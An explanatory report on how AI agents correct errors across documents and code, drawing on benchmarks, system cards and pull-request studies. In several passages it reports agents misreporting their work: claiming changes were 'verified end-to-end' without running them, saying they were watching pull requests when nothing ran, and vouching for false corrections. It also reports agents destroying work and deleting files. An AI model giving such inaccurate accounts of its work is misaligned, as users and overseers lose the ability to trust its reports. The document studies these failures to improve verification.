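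Models also tend to improve things that nobody asked them to improve. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, introduced one or two small bugs into each of 400 short Python functions, so that they knew the smallest possible fix. They measured the surplus as follows:

excess = d(model's version, faulty version) − d(smallest fix, faulty version)

Here d is the number of code tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one version into the other, divided by the length of the longer version. For a bug that needed a change to one line, GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60. Both versions passed the same tests.

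Zhu and colleagues found an average excess of 0.195 across 50 model settings. It fell to 0.131 when the request included the words "keep as much of the original code as possible", and the share of repairs that passed the tests rose by 2.3 percentage points. They found an improvement in every setting. An agent can easily add such an instruction to its own rewriting prompt, but this won't remove the problem, and nobody has shown that it works equally well on prose.

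### DELEGATE-52 and repeated rewriting

Small amounts of damage can build up when an agent edits the same document repeatedly. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured this in 19 models using DELEGATE-52, a benchmark that covers 52 fields of work, including accounting, crystallography, recipes and music notation.

Each task is paired with a second task that undoes it. In one pair, the model splits an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then, in a separate session, merges the files back into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would reproduce the original ledger, so any difference is damage, and nobody has to write a reference answer. Ten round trips make 20 interactions.

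Laban and colleagues measured the difference with a program for each field that breaks a document into parts and compares them. For recipes, ingredients and steps each count for 40% of the score and tips for 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score, but changing it to 0.2 kg does not.

The three strongest models lost about 25% of the content on average after 20 interactions, which is the headline corruption figure. The average loss across all 19 models was 50%.

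| Model | Score after 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with at least one severe error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55.2% |

Severe errors, which are round trips that lower the score by at least ten points, account for about 80% of the total loss. A typical document therefore survives several edits almost intact and then degrades sharply in a single one. In the stronger models, most of the damage was altered content, which is harder for a reader to notice than missing content.

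Longer documents degraded more. GPT-5.4 ended at 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens and at 59.9 on documents of about 10,000. Python code was an exception, and 17 of the 19 models handled it with almost no loss.

The 25% figure is a poor estimate of the damage from one correction. Most corrections change a few places, while these tasks reorganize whole documents, which Laban and colleagues found harder than local edits. The table's first column is closer to what a single correction might do, though it still covers two demanding edits. The 25% figure is a better guide to what happens when an agent rewrites the full README every time one number changes.

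With tools to read and write files and run code, GPT-5.4 ended at 68.3, slightly worse than without them. This isn't a clean test of patching, though, because the model wrote out the file itself in about half of its edits.

These were the strongest models of April 2026, and no results seem to have been published for later ones. Microsoft's follow-up to the study, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, describes the benchmark as a stress test and points out that commercial systems can limit the damage by checking the work between steps, but it gives no measurements of such systems. OpenAI's models improved from 14.7 (GPT-4o) to 71.5 (GPT-5.4) in 16 months, so current models probably lose less than 25%, but how much less is unknown.

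### Regenerating from the source

If a script produced the artifact, rerunning it avoids most of these problems. In the example, one run replaces 0.882 in metrics.json and another redraws the chart, without a model having to copy anything. The agent still needs to check the script for hard-coded text. If the chart's title is hard-coded as "4.2 points ahead of the baseline", the new chart will have a shorter bar but keep the old title.

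Regenerating also discards any manual changes to the old output, so these belong in the source or in a separate override file. Davineni's program works this way for one common type of repository. If another program generates a setting, so that no stored line contains it, Davineni's program adds an override next to the source files and leaves the generated output alone.

A model can regenerate prose from the source too, but the result is a new text. Choudhary's two builds, for example, had no summary in common. If an agent drafted the example's abstract again from results.csv, it would drop the old score, but also every sentence about motivation or method that never came from that file. Regeneration also takes more tokens as the document grows. A 100,000-token document takes 100,000 tokens to regenerate, whereas Wang and colleagues kept LEDGER's targeted edits to about 1,500 tokens at any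 document length.

### Several attempts at the same patch

Patches do the least damage, but anything the agent fails to list stays out of date. One possible remedy is to try more than once. Kikuta tested several ways of doing this on RevPropBench, a benchmark of revisions to files that a user and an assistant built up in conversation.

The benchmark has 50 scenarios from nine areas, including invoices, travel plans and project schedules. Each scenario comes in three sizes, with 10, 50 or 100 values in a JSON file. Kikuta used 30 of the resulting 150 cases to adjust the prompts and the other 120 for the test. A language model proposed the answers, and one person spent more than 32 hours checking them and revised 23 of the 150 cases.

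In every case, the user asks for one change and the model has to work out what else has to change. A new quantity on an invoice changes the line total, the subtotal and every charge calculated from the subtotal. A larger volume of data changes the storage plan only if the volume crosses a threshold. The model answers with a patch, a list of operations that each replace, add or remove one value.

The six models got between 68.3% and 93.0% of cases exactly right in a single pass when they had both the file and the conversation. Most errors were omissions. Kikuta then allowed five calls per case instead of one.

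The methods are easiest to compare on the 88.2% example, which has eight required updates and two protected items. Suppose an agent makes three attempts. Attempt A makes every required update except the one to the memory note. Attempt B makes all eight. Attempt C misses the memory note and the abstract, and wrongly changes the other system's row. The last two columns of the table show what Kikuta measured with five calls.

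| Method | Outcome in the example | Change in fully correct cases, in points | Time compared with one call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection: make one attempt, then review it four times | Depends on what the reviews notice | +0.5 to +8.2 | 3.5 to 6.0 times |
| Accept a change found in any attempt | All eight updates, but one damaged row | −0.8 to +4.8 | Not reported |
| Majority: accept a change found in more than half | Memory note stale | −0.8 to +4.8 | Not reported |
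| Unanimity: accept a change found in all attempts | Memory note and abstract stale | −13.2 to −21.3 | Not reported |
| Medoid: keep the most typical attempt | Attempt A, with the memory note stale | +1.8 to +7.7 | 1.2 to 1.5 times |
| Model selection: ask the model to pick an attempt | Attempt B, if it chooses well | +3.3 to +12.5 | 2.2 to 5.6 times |

(Kikuta reports the change in fully correct cases as one combined range for accepting any change and for majority merging.)

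To find the medoid, the program compares every pair of attempts:

disagreement = number of places where two attempts differ ÷ number of places in either attempt

A and B differ in one of ten places, A and C in two, and B and C in three. The average disagreement with the other two versions is therefore 0.15 for A, 0.20 for B and 0.25 for C, so the program keeps A, the medoid. Choosing the medoid filters out odd mistakes like C's damaged row, but it also rejects B, which is unusual only because it is more thorough.

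Model selection can avoid this. The model receives the request, the conversation, the file and the candidate patches, and chooses one whole patch. It can identify the extra update in B as necessary. In Kikuta's results, selection reduced omissions more than any other method that kept a whole attempt, but the medoid was better at removing unnecessary edits.

For reflection, the model sees the file with its patch applied and looks for four kinds of error: a value that should have changed and didn't, a value that changed for no reason, a wrong new value, and an operation that failed because its target doesn't exist. It then returns only the repairs, or an empty list. The prompt includes an instruction to treat the patch as correct by default, which presumably prevents needless changes but may also be why the reviews found few of the omissions. A second look with nothing new to examine may help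 even less. On a set of questions in *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), GPT-5-mini fell from 96.78% to 96.36% after a second pass, and GPT-5.2 fell from 84.21% to 83.14%.

Requiring unanimity across attempts made the results worse because it can only remove changes from a patch, and these models already made too few. The problem is more severe for lists of values. If one attempt adds or removes an entry, the program treats the entire list as a single value, so any disagreement about the list discards every change inside it.

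If a revision needs ten changes and an attempt makes each one with probability 0.98, a single attempt gets all ten right about 82% of the time. If five attempts failed independently, all five would contain all ten changes only 36% of the time, while a majority vote on each change would get all ten right about 99.9% of the time. In Kikuta's actual results, both the drop and the gain were much smaller. The attempts evidently tended to miss the same changes, and voting can't recover a dependent that the model overlooks every time.

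Extra attempts also cost money. With the GPT models, the price rose roughly in proportion to the number of calls. With the Qwen models, five calls cost 5.7 to 7.5 times as much as one when the model chose among the attempts, because it reasoned at length about the choice. The benefits mostly levelled off after four or five calls. Kikuta recommends three attempts and a selection call, or the medoid of three attempts if waiting time matters. The medoid took only 1.1 to 1.4 times as long as one call because the attempts can run at the same time.

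Comparing repeated attempts is easier with one JSON file than with a project. To compare three attempts at the 88.2% correction, an agent would need three copies of the folder and of its memory, and it couldn't take back an email it had sent during one of them. Every case also begins with a user's request, so the results don't show whether repeated attempts would help an agent notice its own error.

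### A rule for each kind of dependent

In general, an agent should regenerate any artifact that has a working script, patch errors that have a definite location, and rewrite only passages whose argument no longer holds.

| Kind of item | In the example | How to correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Source | results.csv | Correct the scoring program and rerun it, then confirm that only the 41 rows changed |
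| Calculated value | metrics.json | Rerun the script, or recalculate and patch the field if there is no script |
| Generated file | Chart | Rerun the script after checking it for typed-in text |
| Exact or reformatted copy | Dataset card, README row | Patch it, finding the place by its field or row name |
| Paraphrase | "nearly nine in ten" | Patch the phrase after reading the sentences around it |
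| Verdict | "beats the baseline" | Judge it again, then patch the sentence or rewrite the passage that argues for it |
| Stored memory | Memory note | Replace the old note, because a second note beside it would leave both in use |
| Record of the past | Changelog entry | Leave it alone and add a new entry about the correction |

The verdict is the hardest case to decide in advance. If "beats the baseline" is a single remark, a patch is enough. If the conclusion goes on to explain why the method won and recommends that others adopt it, changing only those three words would leave an explanation and a recommendation that make no sense. None of these experiments shows how much of a text has to depend on the wrong fact before rewriting becomes the better choice. An agent can limit the risk of rewriting by giving the model only the affected paragraphs and patching the new versions into the document,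 so that the model never has to reproduce the rest.

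## Checking the result and reporting the correction

An agent that has corrected everything on its list still doesn't know whether the list was complete or whether each edit worked. Six checks can settle most of that, and they work best in this order:

1. Search for the old value in all its forms, in the project folder and in stored memory.
2. Recalculate the derived values from the source.
3. Compare the artifacts field by field with the recalculated values.
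4. Open the rendered outputs, such as charts and slides, and look at them.
5. Compare the protected content with a copy saved before the correction.
6. Have a reviewer who hasn't seen the agent's conversation read the result.

Recalculation comes before comparison because files can match and still all be wrong. The reviewer comes last because a check applies only to the version checked. Anthropic gives an example in its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the developer's report on its tests of the models. Claude ran a translation script and then changed the code. It still presented the change as "verified by tonight's run", and the user had to push it to run the final version. If a late check leads to another edit, the agent has to repeat any earlier check that the edit could affect.

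### Searching and recalculating

In the 88.2% example, the agent repeats its earlier search for every form of the old value. Even after a perfect correction, the agent will still find the other system's genuine score, the old changelog entry, and the new entry that explains the correction. It therefore shouldn't keep editing until the search returns no matches.

Searching for only one form of an error can lead an agent to conclude wrongly that none remain. In another case that Anthropic describes, Claude was monitoring a software release and reported no sign of errors. It had searched for one error name while 77,000 errors accumulated under other names.

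The agent has to recalculate the score from the answers themselves, giving no points for blanks, because an uncorrected results.csv would give 441 out of 500 again. It should also rescore the baseline and the other system if the same program marked them. If the baseline's 84% included points for blanks too, the new verdict could be as wrong as the old one.

Some wrong numbers can be identified only by recalculating them. An earlier card listed Claude Sonnet 4.6 as speeding up a training task by a factor of 16.53, but Anthropic's own analysis had produced 22.33. The 16.53 figure was correct for Claude Opus 4.5, so somebody may have copied it from the wrong row. A search for 16.53 would find it listed for both models but wouldn't show which entry was wrong.

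### Looking for what is missing

The third check needs a list of every place that should contain the new value. The agent should build this list from the source and its dependents, not from the files it edited. *What My Checks Missed After an AI Agent Deleted 474 Files* (2026) illustrates why with an agent that moved bookmarks from a folder of notes into one table and deleted the notes. The user counted the deletions, opened four files that the agent had kept, compared about eight rows of the table with the original notes, and found no problems.

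The conversion had taken only the first web address from each note. Ninety notes contained more than one, and recovering the rest added 196 rows to the original 723. The user's sample happened to come from notes with a single address. Sampling more rows wouldn't have helped much, because the missing addresses had no rows.

Totals can also match when the output contains errors. The same article includes a small exercise with five invented notes and a hand-written list of the correct results. In one faulty output, a wrong address replaces a right one, so the numbers of rows and distinct addresses stay the same. Only comparing each address with its note reveals the error. In the 88.2% example, the agent should likewise compare each named field with 0.800. This also catches a typing error such as 80.2%, which a search for the old value would miss.

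The agent has to open the chart image to check it. A script can run without errors and save the new chart in one folder while the README still displays the old one from another. The agent should also compare the bars with the numbers, since a chart can look normal and still plot the wrong data. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 originally charted one benchmark using scores from a public set of test questions. Anthropic later replaced that chart with one showing scores on the semi-private set.

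The fifth check guards against over-editing. In the example, the agent compares the other system's row and the old changelog entry with the saved copy and expects no difference. Agents do lose good work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that these models took fewer reckless actions than earlier ones, but that the largest group of the remaining actions involved Claude destroying its own work.

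### A reviewer without the agent's context

The reviewer can be a person or a separate model session, and should receive the finished documents and the correct result but not the agent's account of what it did. Someone told that the agent "updated the abstract" may skim it. If the reviewer knows only that the method got 400 of 500 right, against 84% for the baseline, there is a good chance they will notice that "nearly nine in ten" is wrong.

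A reviewer can also notice work that nobody was responsible for. In *What My Checks Missed*, eight agents each converted a different repository and reported success. None of them updated the shared document that tracked the whole job, because each was careful to leave the others' work alone. The user noticed the omission only by reading the eight reports together.

Anthropic did something similar when it gave Claude Mythos 5 its draft of the alignment chapter for the newer model, along with access to internal discussions, and asked whether the draft misrepresented or omitted anything important. The figures that Mythos 5 spot-checked matched the underlying data, and its criticisms were mostly about omissions. Mythos 5 had a lot of context, but that context included the original discussions as well as the draft, so it could compare the two.

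Using the same model to write and review a text can bias the review. When Anthropic told Claude Mythos 5.1 that Claude had written a transcript, the model graded it slightly more leniently. It is easy to avoid telling the reviewer who wrote the text, but a different model or a person may be a better reviewer, because two sessions of the same model could overlook the same phrase.

### Which check catches which error

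Suppose the correction missed one of the eight places in the 88.2% example or damaged one of the two protected items. Suppose also that the reviewer reads the README, the dataset card, the abstract and the conclusion, but doesn't see the chart, the memory note or the earlier version. The table lists the checks that should reveal each error. The entries follow from how each check works and are not experimental results.

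| Error left after the correction | Checks that should reveal it |
|---|---|
| Blanks still marked correct in results.csv | Recalculation |
| 0.882 in metrics.json | Search, recalculation, field comparison |
| 0.882 in the dataset card | Search, field comparison, reviewer |
| 88.2% in the method's README row | Search, field comparison, reviewer |
| "Nearly nine in ten" in the abstract | Reviewer |
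| "Beats the baseline" in the conclusion | Reviewer |
| The old chart | Opening the chart |
| 88.2% in the memory note | Search, if it includes stored memory |
| The other system's row changed to 80.0% | Comparison with the saved copy |
| The old changelog entry changed to 80.0% | Comparison with the saved copy |

Seven of the ten errors in this table are each caught by only one check. The other three are ordinary numbers in text files, where three checks overlap. An agent that stops after several searches and comparisons has therefore checked the easiest places three times without checking the abstract, the conclusion or the chart. Field comparison is the only check the agent could skip without missing any of these errors, but it is the most reliable way to catch an incorrect replacement value.

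### Why the agent's own word is weak evidence

When an agent says it has updated everything, it is usually relying on the same list that guided its edits. If the agent never thought of the memory note, it can sincerely report that nothing is left to correct. Agents also sometimes report checks they didn't carry out.

In the clearest case from the June card, Claude had rebuilt a workflow that produced a revenue report. It checked the code's types and structure and simulated the permissions, but never ran the workflow. It then told the user that the change was "verified end-to-end", which overstated what its checks had covered. The user ran the workflow immediately and got an error.

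Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes a case closer to self-correction. A researcher doubted a README's statement that Claude Haiku 4.5 had produced a set of transcripts, and asked Claude to look into it. Claude sent a second agent, which couldn't find the answer and guessed Claude Opus 4.7. Claude checked a few side details, said its earlier answer was wrong, named Opus 4.7 as the source and added "I verified this myself". A colleague later confirmed that the README was right. Because a correction can replace a true value with a false one, as it did here, the new value needs at least as much checking as the old one.

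In another case from the same card, a user asked Claude to watch several pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, until they were ready to merge. Claude kept reporting in its status updates that it was watching them, although nothing was running. It didn't admit this until the user asked directly.

Anthropic picked these examples partly for their severity, so they don't show how often such claims occur. Several sets of figures give some idea, but each measures something different:

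| What Anthropic measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Everyday uses of Claude Mythos 5 in a group of false claims that work was done or verified | 16 of 886 (1.8%) |
| Training episodes in which Claude Mythos 5.1's final report clearly contradicted its actions | 0.18%, compared with 0.59% for Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Summaries of flawed coding work that left out an important failure | 3.7% for Claude Opus 4.8, compared with 27.6% for Claude Mythos Preview |

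None of these figures gives the probability that "everything is updated" is false. The first two cover all uses or episodes, including those where the model had nothing to hide, and the classifier behind the second flags only clear-cut cases. The third covers only cases where the work was already flawed, which is perhaps more relevant, but Anthropic inserted the flawed work into the conversation and kept the examples short. The trend seems to be improving, but Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that Mythos 5.1 often "exaggerates the completeness of its work".

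*AgentSWE* (2026) is a benchmark in which agents build or modify other agents. In two of its three kinds of task, records of the work contradicted nine of the builders' final reports, and all nine claimed completion. In four of them, the builder vouched for code that had never run in its final form. Another 21 reports admitted partial completion or failure, and the records contradicted none of these. An agent's admission that work is unfinished is therefore much safer to believe than its claim to have finished.

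In the third kind of task, an agent described its own actions after finishing. In 13 of 33 runs (39%), the records contradicted at least one of its statements. Each run covered several test cases, so the share of false statements was probably lower.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) sorts 339 false or unsupported claims into misreported observations, misattributed evidence, overstated success and faulty technical explanations. In one case, an agent reported that it had repaired a database's setup, but its code discarded every command meant to create the tables.

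The study includes only claims that a user challenged and the agent then admitted were wrong, so it misses false claims that nobody questioned. A few of the admissions may also be false, since some agents give in when accused of errors they didn't make. The collection is therefore better evidence of what kinds of false reports agents make than of how often they make them.

### Pull requests that don't match their descriptions

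A pull request comes with a description for the people who decide whether to accept it, so researchers can compare what an agent wrote with what it changed. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, did this for 23,247 pull requests from five coding agents. They scored each one with the formula

similarity = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type

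Scope measures whether the description's length suits the amount of code changed. The second term measures whether the agent modified the kinds of file it mentioned, and the third measures whether the wording suits the kind of task. Gong and colleagues counted any score below 0.61 as a serious mismatch and found 406 cases, or 1.7%.

This formula is crude. In a comparison with human judgements of 600 pull requests, 74.2% of the mismatches it flagged were real, and it found 54.8% of the real mismatches. If those rates held for the whole collection, the true share of mismatches would be about 2.4%. They may not hold, because the 600 were not a simple random sample.

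Gong and colleagues also sorted 432 partly or wholly mismatched descriptions by type. The most common type, at 45.4%, described changes that the agent had not made, though some of these may be abandoned work rather than false reports of finished work. Another 22.0% left out significant changes, and 18.8% were placeholders or boilerplate. Across all five agents, people accepted 115 of the 406 serious mismatches. GitHub Copilot produced 234 of the 406, and people accepted only 3.4% of those. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check for empty changes and for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it".

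*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) reports better results for agents. It used language models to measure how closely descriptions resembled the code changes, and agents scored slightly higher than people (0.94 against 0.93 on one measure, and 0.83 against 0.78 on another). But resemblance is a weak test of truth, because a false description can still resemble the change, as when "updated the README and the chart" describes a change to the README alone. When Gong and colleagues tried a similarity model for detecting mismatches, it flagged 60% of all pull requests and performed far worse than their simple formula.

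*Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026) found that agents described individual commits a little better than people did (0.72 against 0.68) but summarized whole pull requests a little worse (0.86 against 0.88). The differences are small, but the same pattern would be a drawback in reports of corrections, because the reader mainly needs to know whether the whole job is complete.

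All these studies compare the description of a change with the change itself. In the 88.2% example, an agent could write "corrected the score in results.csv and metrics.json" and change exactly those two files. The description would match the change perfectly, but six places would still be out of date. The low rate of mismatches is therefore not evidence that corrections are complete.

### What to put in a correction record

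A correction record tells other people what was wrong and what they may need to do about it. For the 88.2% example, it could look like this, with a few invented details added:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Old and new value | 441 of 500 correct (88.2%), now 400 of 500 (80.0%) |
| Effect | The method trails the baseline by 4 points. It does not lead by 4.2 |
| Cause | The scoring program gave points for 41 blank answers |
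| Changed | Scoring program, results.csv, metrics.json, dataset card, README row, abstract, conclusion, chart, memory note |
| Checked and left alone | The baseline and the other system, both rescored with the same results as before; the old changelog entry |
| Not reached | Downloaded copies of the dataset card; slides that a colleague made from the old chart |
| Who may have used the old value | Anyone who downloaded the card before the correction; the editor who agreed to publish the result |

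"Checked and left alone" and "Not reached" must stay separate, because readers will otherwise assume that anything not mentioned was checked and found correct. In one of Anthropic's examples from June, Claude wrote in a test report that two stored passwords with the same name could be confused. It had opened a session to test this but had done nothing in it. Claude later conceded that "we never looked" and that its wording had implied an observation.

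The last two rows matter most once copies have left the project. The agent can't edit a colleague's slides, but it can tell the colleague about the correction, or at least tell the user whom to contact.

Anthropic's corrections vary in how much detail they give. A dated entry in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 identifies the section and changes one score from 70.7% to 70.6%. The entry gives no cause, but it is probably detailed enough for a difference of a tenth of a point. The card for Claude Opus 4.5 had misdescribed which benchmark questions Anthropic used in training. The correction states which ones the company had used and adds that the reported scores came from questions outside the training data. Most readers would need that last detail to judge whether they can still trust the scores.

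The fullest example concerns the training-speed test mentioned earlier. Anthropic discovered that past runs had used different types of processor, which affected the results. It reran the test on one fixed setup for all recent models and published the old and new figures side by side for eight of them. The figure for Claude Opus 4.7, for instance, rose from 34.77 to 50.67. Anthropic also explained the cause and said that the overall trend was unchanged. One small flaw is that the column of published values lists 22.33 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, although the earlier card had printed 16.53. The printed figure appears only in notes outside the column.

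An outside tester, Gray Swan, found a different fault. Some runs labelled "without thinking" had let the model reason before answering, because a default setting had changed. In its September card, Anthropic explains the cause and mentions the error in both affected sections. But it doesn't name the earlier cards or put the old figures next to the new ones, so anyone who had relied on an old figure would have to look for it.

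### A published post-mortem

Agentic Field Notes' *Post-Mortem* describes a correction that reached several artifacts. An agent that monitored advertising campaigns and could only make recommendations wrote a daily report whose top finding was that a whole family of campaigns was advertising products on their own pages, which would have been a setup error. The agent had assumed that each campaign advertised the product in its title, but the campaigns advertised secondary products on the main product's page, as the operator had intended.

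The operator noticed that the finding didn't fit the way they had built the campaigns, and asked about it. Comparing the two relevant fields in the source data settled the question in about two minutes. The correction removed the false finding, re-ranked the others and described one weak campaign as inefficient instead of wrongly set up. It covered both the readable report and the data file for other programs, and updated the "latest" pointer, which presumably leads people or programs to the newest report. If the pointer had still led to the old version, they would have kept receiving the error even though the project's files were all correct.

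Finally, a rule was added to the agent's memory never to infer the advertised product from a campaign's name. The author expects this to prevent the mistake in future, but an agent may still break a stored rule. In the unwatched pull requests case, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote itself a rule about proper monitoring after the user's second correction, then broke it several times.

This is one author's anonymized account, with no files for readers to inspect. It leaves open whether earlier daily reports had made the same claim and whether anyone checked the corrected version. Because a person noticed the error, the case shows how far a correction can spread once someone has asked the right question, but not whether the agent would have asked it.

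### When deletion is not removal

Some mistakes continue to do harm after every visible copy is correct. Suppose the script that uploads the dataset in the example contains an access key, and the agent notices and deletes it. Earlier commits still contain the key. It may also remain in other people's copies of the repository, the logs of any automatic run that printed it, and any software package built before the deletion. The user who lost 196 web addresses recovered them from deleted notes in the version history, which would also have kept a deleted password.

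In its documentation on removing sensitive data from a repository, GitHub advises people to revoke or replace the secret first. They can rewrite the history later, but GitHub warns that the old commits can survive in clones, forks, cached pages and pull requests. Revocation works because a copied key is useful only while the service accepts it, so revoking the key disables every copy, including those that nobody can find.

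When the old value is an exposed key, the agent, or someone with the necessary access, should confirm that the service now rejects it, that the programs that need access work with the new key, and that the service's access log shows no unexplained use while the old key was exposed. A search of the current files can't show that the problem is over. In the correction record, "who may have used the old value" becomes the most urgent entry.

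Software vulnerabilities raise a similar problem when several products each contain a copy of the same code. In September 2023, Google fixed a dangerous flaw in how its Chrome browser handled WebP images. The public vulnerability record, CVE-2023-4863, at first listed only Chrome. But the faulty code was in libwebp, a shared library that many other programs included, and fixing Chrome did not fix those programs. Mozilla had to release its own update for Firefox, and the record later listed libwebp as well.

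A fix can also miss part of the problem within a single copy. The record for CVE-2021-45046 describes the first fix for the Log4Shell flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging library, as incomplete in certain configurations. The record for CVE-2014-7169 likewise traces a flaw in Bash, a common command-line program, to an incomplete fix for the Shellshock vulnerability. Human developers made these mistakes, but an agent could easily make the same ones if it tests only the attack in the original report. It should also test variations of that attack and search for other copies of the faulty code, including renamed copies and those inside compiled packages. Its record should list every product that still needs its own update.

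## Keeping documentation and instruction files in step with corrected code

When an agent corrects a program, text that describes the program can become false without any test failing. Suppose that in the 88.2% example, a comment above the scoring function reads "blank answers count as correct". Once the agent fixes the function, the comment is false, and the next person or agent to read it may well restore the old behaviour.

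### Checking text as it stands, or when the code changes

*Deep Just-In-Time Inconsistency Detection Between Comments and Source Code* (Panthaplackel, Li et al., 2020) distinguishes two ways to find comments that no longer match the code. Post hoc detection compares a comment with the current code, perhaps years after they diverged. Just-in-time detection runs when somebody changes the code, before the change enters the project, so the checker can also use the old version. That helps because the comment presumably matched the old version. In one of the paper's examples, a developer changed a method to return a set instead of an array, but the comment still described an array. Comparing the old code with the new showed which word in the comment had become wrong.

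Early tools for finding mismatches between comments and code mostly worked after the fact and covered a narrow range of claims. *Investigating the Impact of Code Comment Inconsistency on Bug Introducing* (Radmanesh, Imani et al., 2024) describes several of them. iComment, from 2007, extracted rules about locks and function calls from comments in four large projects, including Linux, and checked whether the code obeyed them. Of the 60 mismatches it found, 33 were errors in the code and 27 were errors in the comments, so a mismatch alone doesn't show which side to correct. A successor, @tComment, turned comments about null values and exceptions into tests. Later tools tracked renamed identifiers or applied machine learning to code changes.

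Panthaplackel and colleagues compared the two settings on Java comments, half of them stale. Their three post hoc models were right 59% to 65% of the time, and their basic just-in-time models about 78%. A crude rule that flagged any comment containing a word the change had deleted from the code was right 70% of the time. Knowing what had changed evidently mattered more than having a sophisticated model, and an agent correcting its own code always has this information.

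References to named parts of a program are easy to check, both when the code changes and afterwards. *Detecting Outdated Code Element References in Software Repository Documentation* (2022) introduced DOCER, a method that flags a name if it remains in the documentation after every instance has been removed from the code. DOCER found at least one outdated reference in more than a quarter of the 1,000 most popular projects on GitHub. *Wait, wasn't that code here before?* (Tan, Wagner and Treude, 2023) presents a tool that uses this method to scan the documentation whenever somebody submits a pull request.

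Claims about behaviour are harder to check. One method in an Apache library was documented as treating capital and small letters as the same, but it treated them as different. The comparison happened several function calls deeper, and GPT-4.1-mini usually missed the mismatch when asked about it. *CASCADE* (Kiecker, Sparka and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write tests from the documentation alone, then runs them on the code. Because the model may misread the documentation, it also writes a new version of the method from the same text. CASCADE reports a mismatch only if the existing code fails a test that the new version passes, and the new version fails no test that the existing code passes. It found 13 previously unknown mismatches in real projects, and developers have fixed ten of them.

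Language models are better at noticing a mismatch between code and documentation when the documentation is wrong than when the code is. Across the seven models in *Measuring LLM Trust Allocation Across Conflicting Software Artifacts* (2026), the net gain in detection was 54.8 to 76.5 percentage points for documentation errors, but only 14.0 to 42.5 for code errors. A model is therefore more likely to notice documentation left outdated by a correct fix than a mistaken fix that contradicts a correct comment.

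Stale comments also seem to precede bugs. Radmanesh and colleagues found that changes with inconsistent comments were about 1.5 times as likely to lead to a bug-introducing commit as changes with consistent comments, and the association was strongest soon after the change. They used GPT-3.5 to judge consistency. Hurried work could also explain the association, since it could cause both the stale comment and the bug.

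### Do agents update documentation when they fix code?

*Documentation Drift in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (De Michele and Tantithamthavorn, 2026) examines 29,669 pull requests that five coding agents opened between December 2024 and August 2025. All of them changed at least one code file, but 63.2% changed no documentation file. Among merged pull requests, 44.8% of those adding features included a documentation file, compared with 23.2% of fixes.

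The absence of a documentation file from a change is only a loose proxy for inconsistency. A fix that makes the code do what its documentation already described needs no new text, which may partly explain the low figure for fixes. But an unrelated changelog entry counts as updated documentation. The measure also excludes comments inside code files and documentation hosted elsewhere, so an agent would get no credit for correcting the comment above the scoring function.

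The study has no human baseline either, because the dataset doesn't list the files that people changed in their pull requests. People might do better or worse than 63.2%. A comparison is feasible because Yamasaki, Joshua and colleagues (2026), in *Who Writes the Docs in SE 3.0?*, retrieved file lists for human pull requests from GitHub, though only for those labelled as documentation work. They also found that 29.0% of agents' pull requests with that label changed no documentation file, compared with 16.6% of people's, so the label doesn't reliably show whether a pull request changed documentation files.

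The link between missing documentation and later fixes depends on how the fixes are counted. Pull requests that included documentation averaged 3.78 later fixes to the same files within 30 days, compared with 2.11 for those without. But the documented ones were 3.9 times as large, so there were more files for later fixes to touch. Grouping pull requests by their number of code files did not reverse the result. De Michele and Tantithamthavorn attribute this to their count including fixes that touched the documentation files.

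The link reversed only in the comparison of individual code files. Of the files changed without documentation, 15.3% had a fix within 30 days, compared with 14.1% of files changed with it. After 90 days, the figures were 16.6% and 14.9%. These differences are small, and the comparison doesn't control for the type of task. Fixes seldom include documentation, and a file that has just needed one fix may be more likely to need another, so the missing documentation may not have caused the extra fixes.

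Agents that update documentation usually do so after changing the code. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (Gao and Chen, 2026) found that agents' pull requests with several commits changed code first 4.7 times as often as they changed documentation first. Gao and Chen also studied 557 recorded working sessions and found no case in which an agent explicitly checked code against documentation.

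### READU, stage by stage

*READU* (Baek, Krampf and Pradel, 2026) describes a system that looks for documentation errors at each commit and drafts repairs. It covers READMEs, guides and similar files anywhere in a repository, but targets only errors that the commit introduced.

A commit filter runs first because most commits don't affect documentation. It keeps every commit that edits a documentation file. A language model reads the code changes in the rest and keeps any commit that could plausibly make the documentation wrong. Of the 6,000 commits in the main test, 1,804 passed. The filter discarded only 9 of the 268 commits in which any of the tested methods found a genuine error.

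Two agents then examine each remaining commit in parallel. The internal checker starts from the changed lines, searches the documentation for related terms, and reports any statement that conflicts with the repository. In one Linux commit, a developer renamed a field from "mmap" to "mmap_prepare". The checker found a guide that still listed the old field. The same guide also used "mmap()" for a memory operation whose name had not changed, so replacing every "mmap" would have introduced errors.

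The external checker compares the documentation with facts outside the repository, such as whether a web address still works or what another project's software supports. For example, it found that the security library Spring Boot relies on now supported X, which a Spring Boot guide had omitted from its list of common login providers.

Next, an alert judge, a single call to a language model, removes duplicates, speculation and problems that existed before the commit. In AutoGPT, the external checker flagged a README that allowed Node.js 16.10 while the project required version 22. The judge rejected the alert because the mismatch predated the commit.

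Finally, a repair agent makes the smallest patch that removes the contradiction, rereads the changed passages and checks the diff. For Linux, it changed the field name in the guide and did not change the memory operation.

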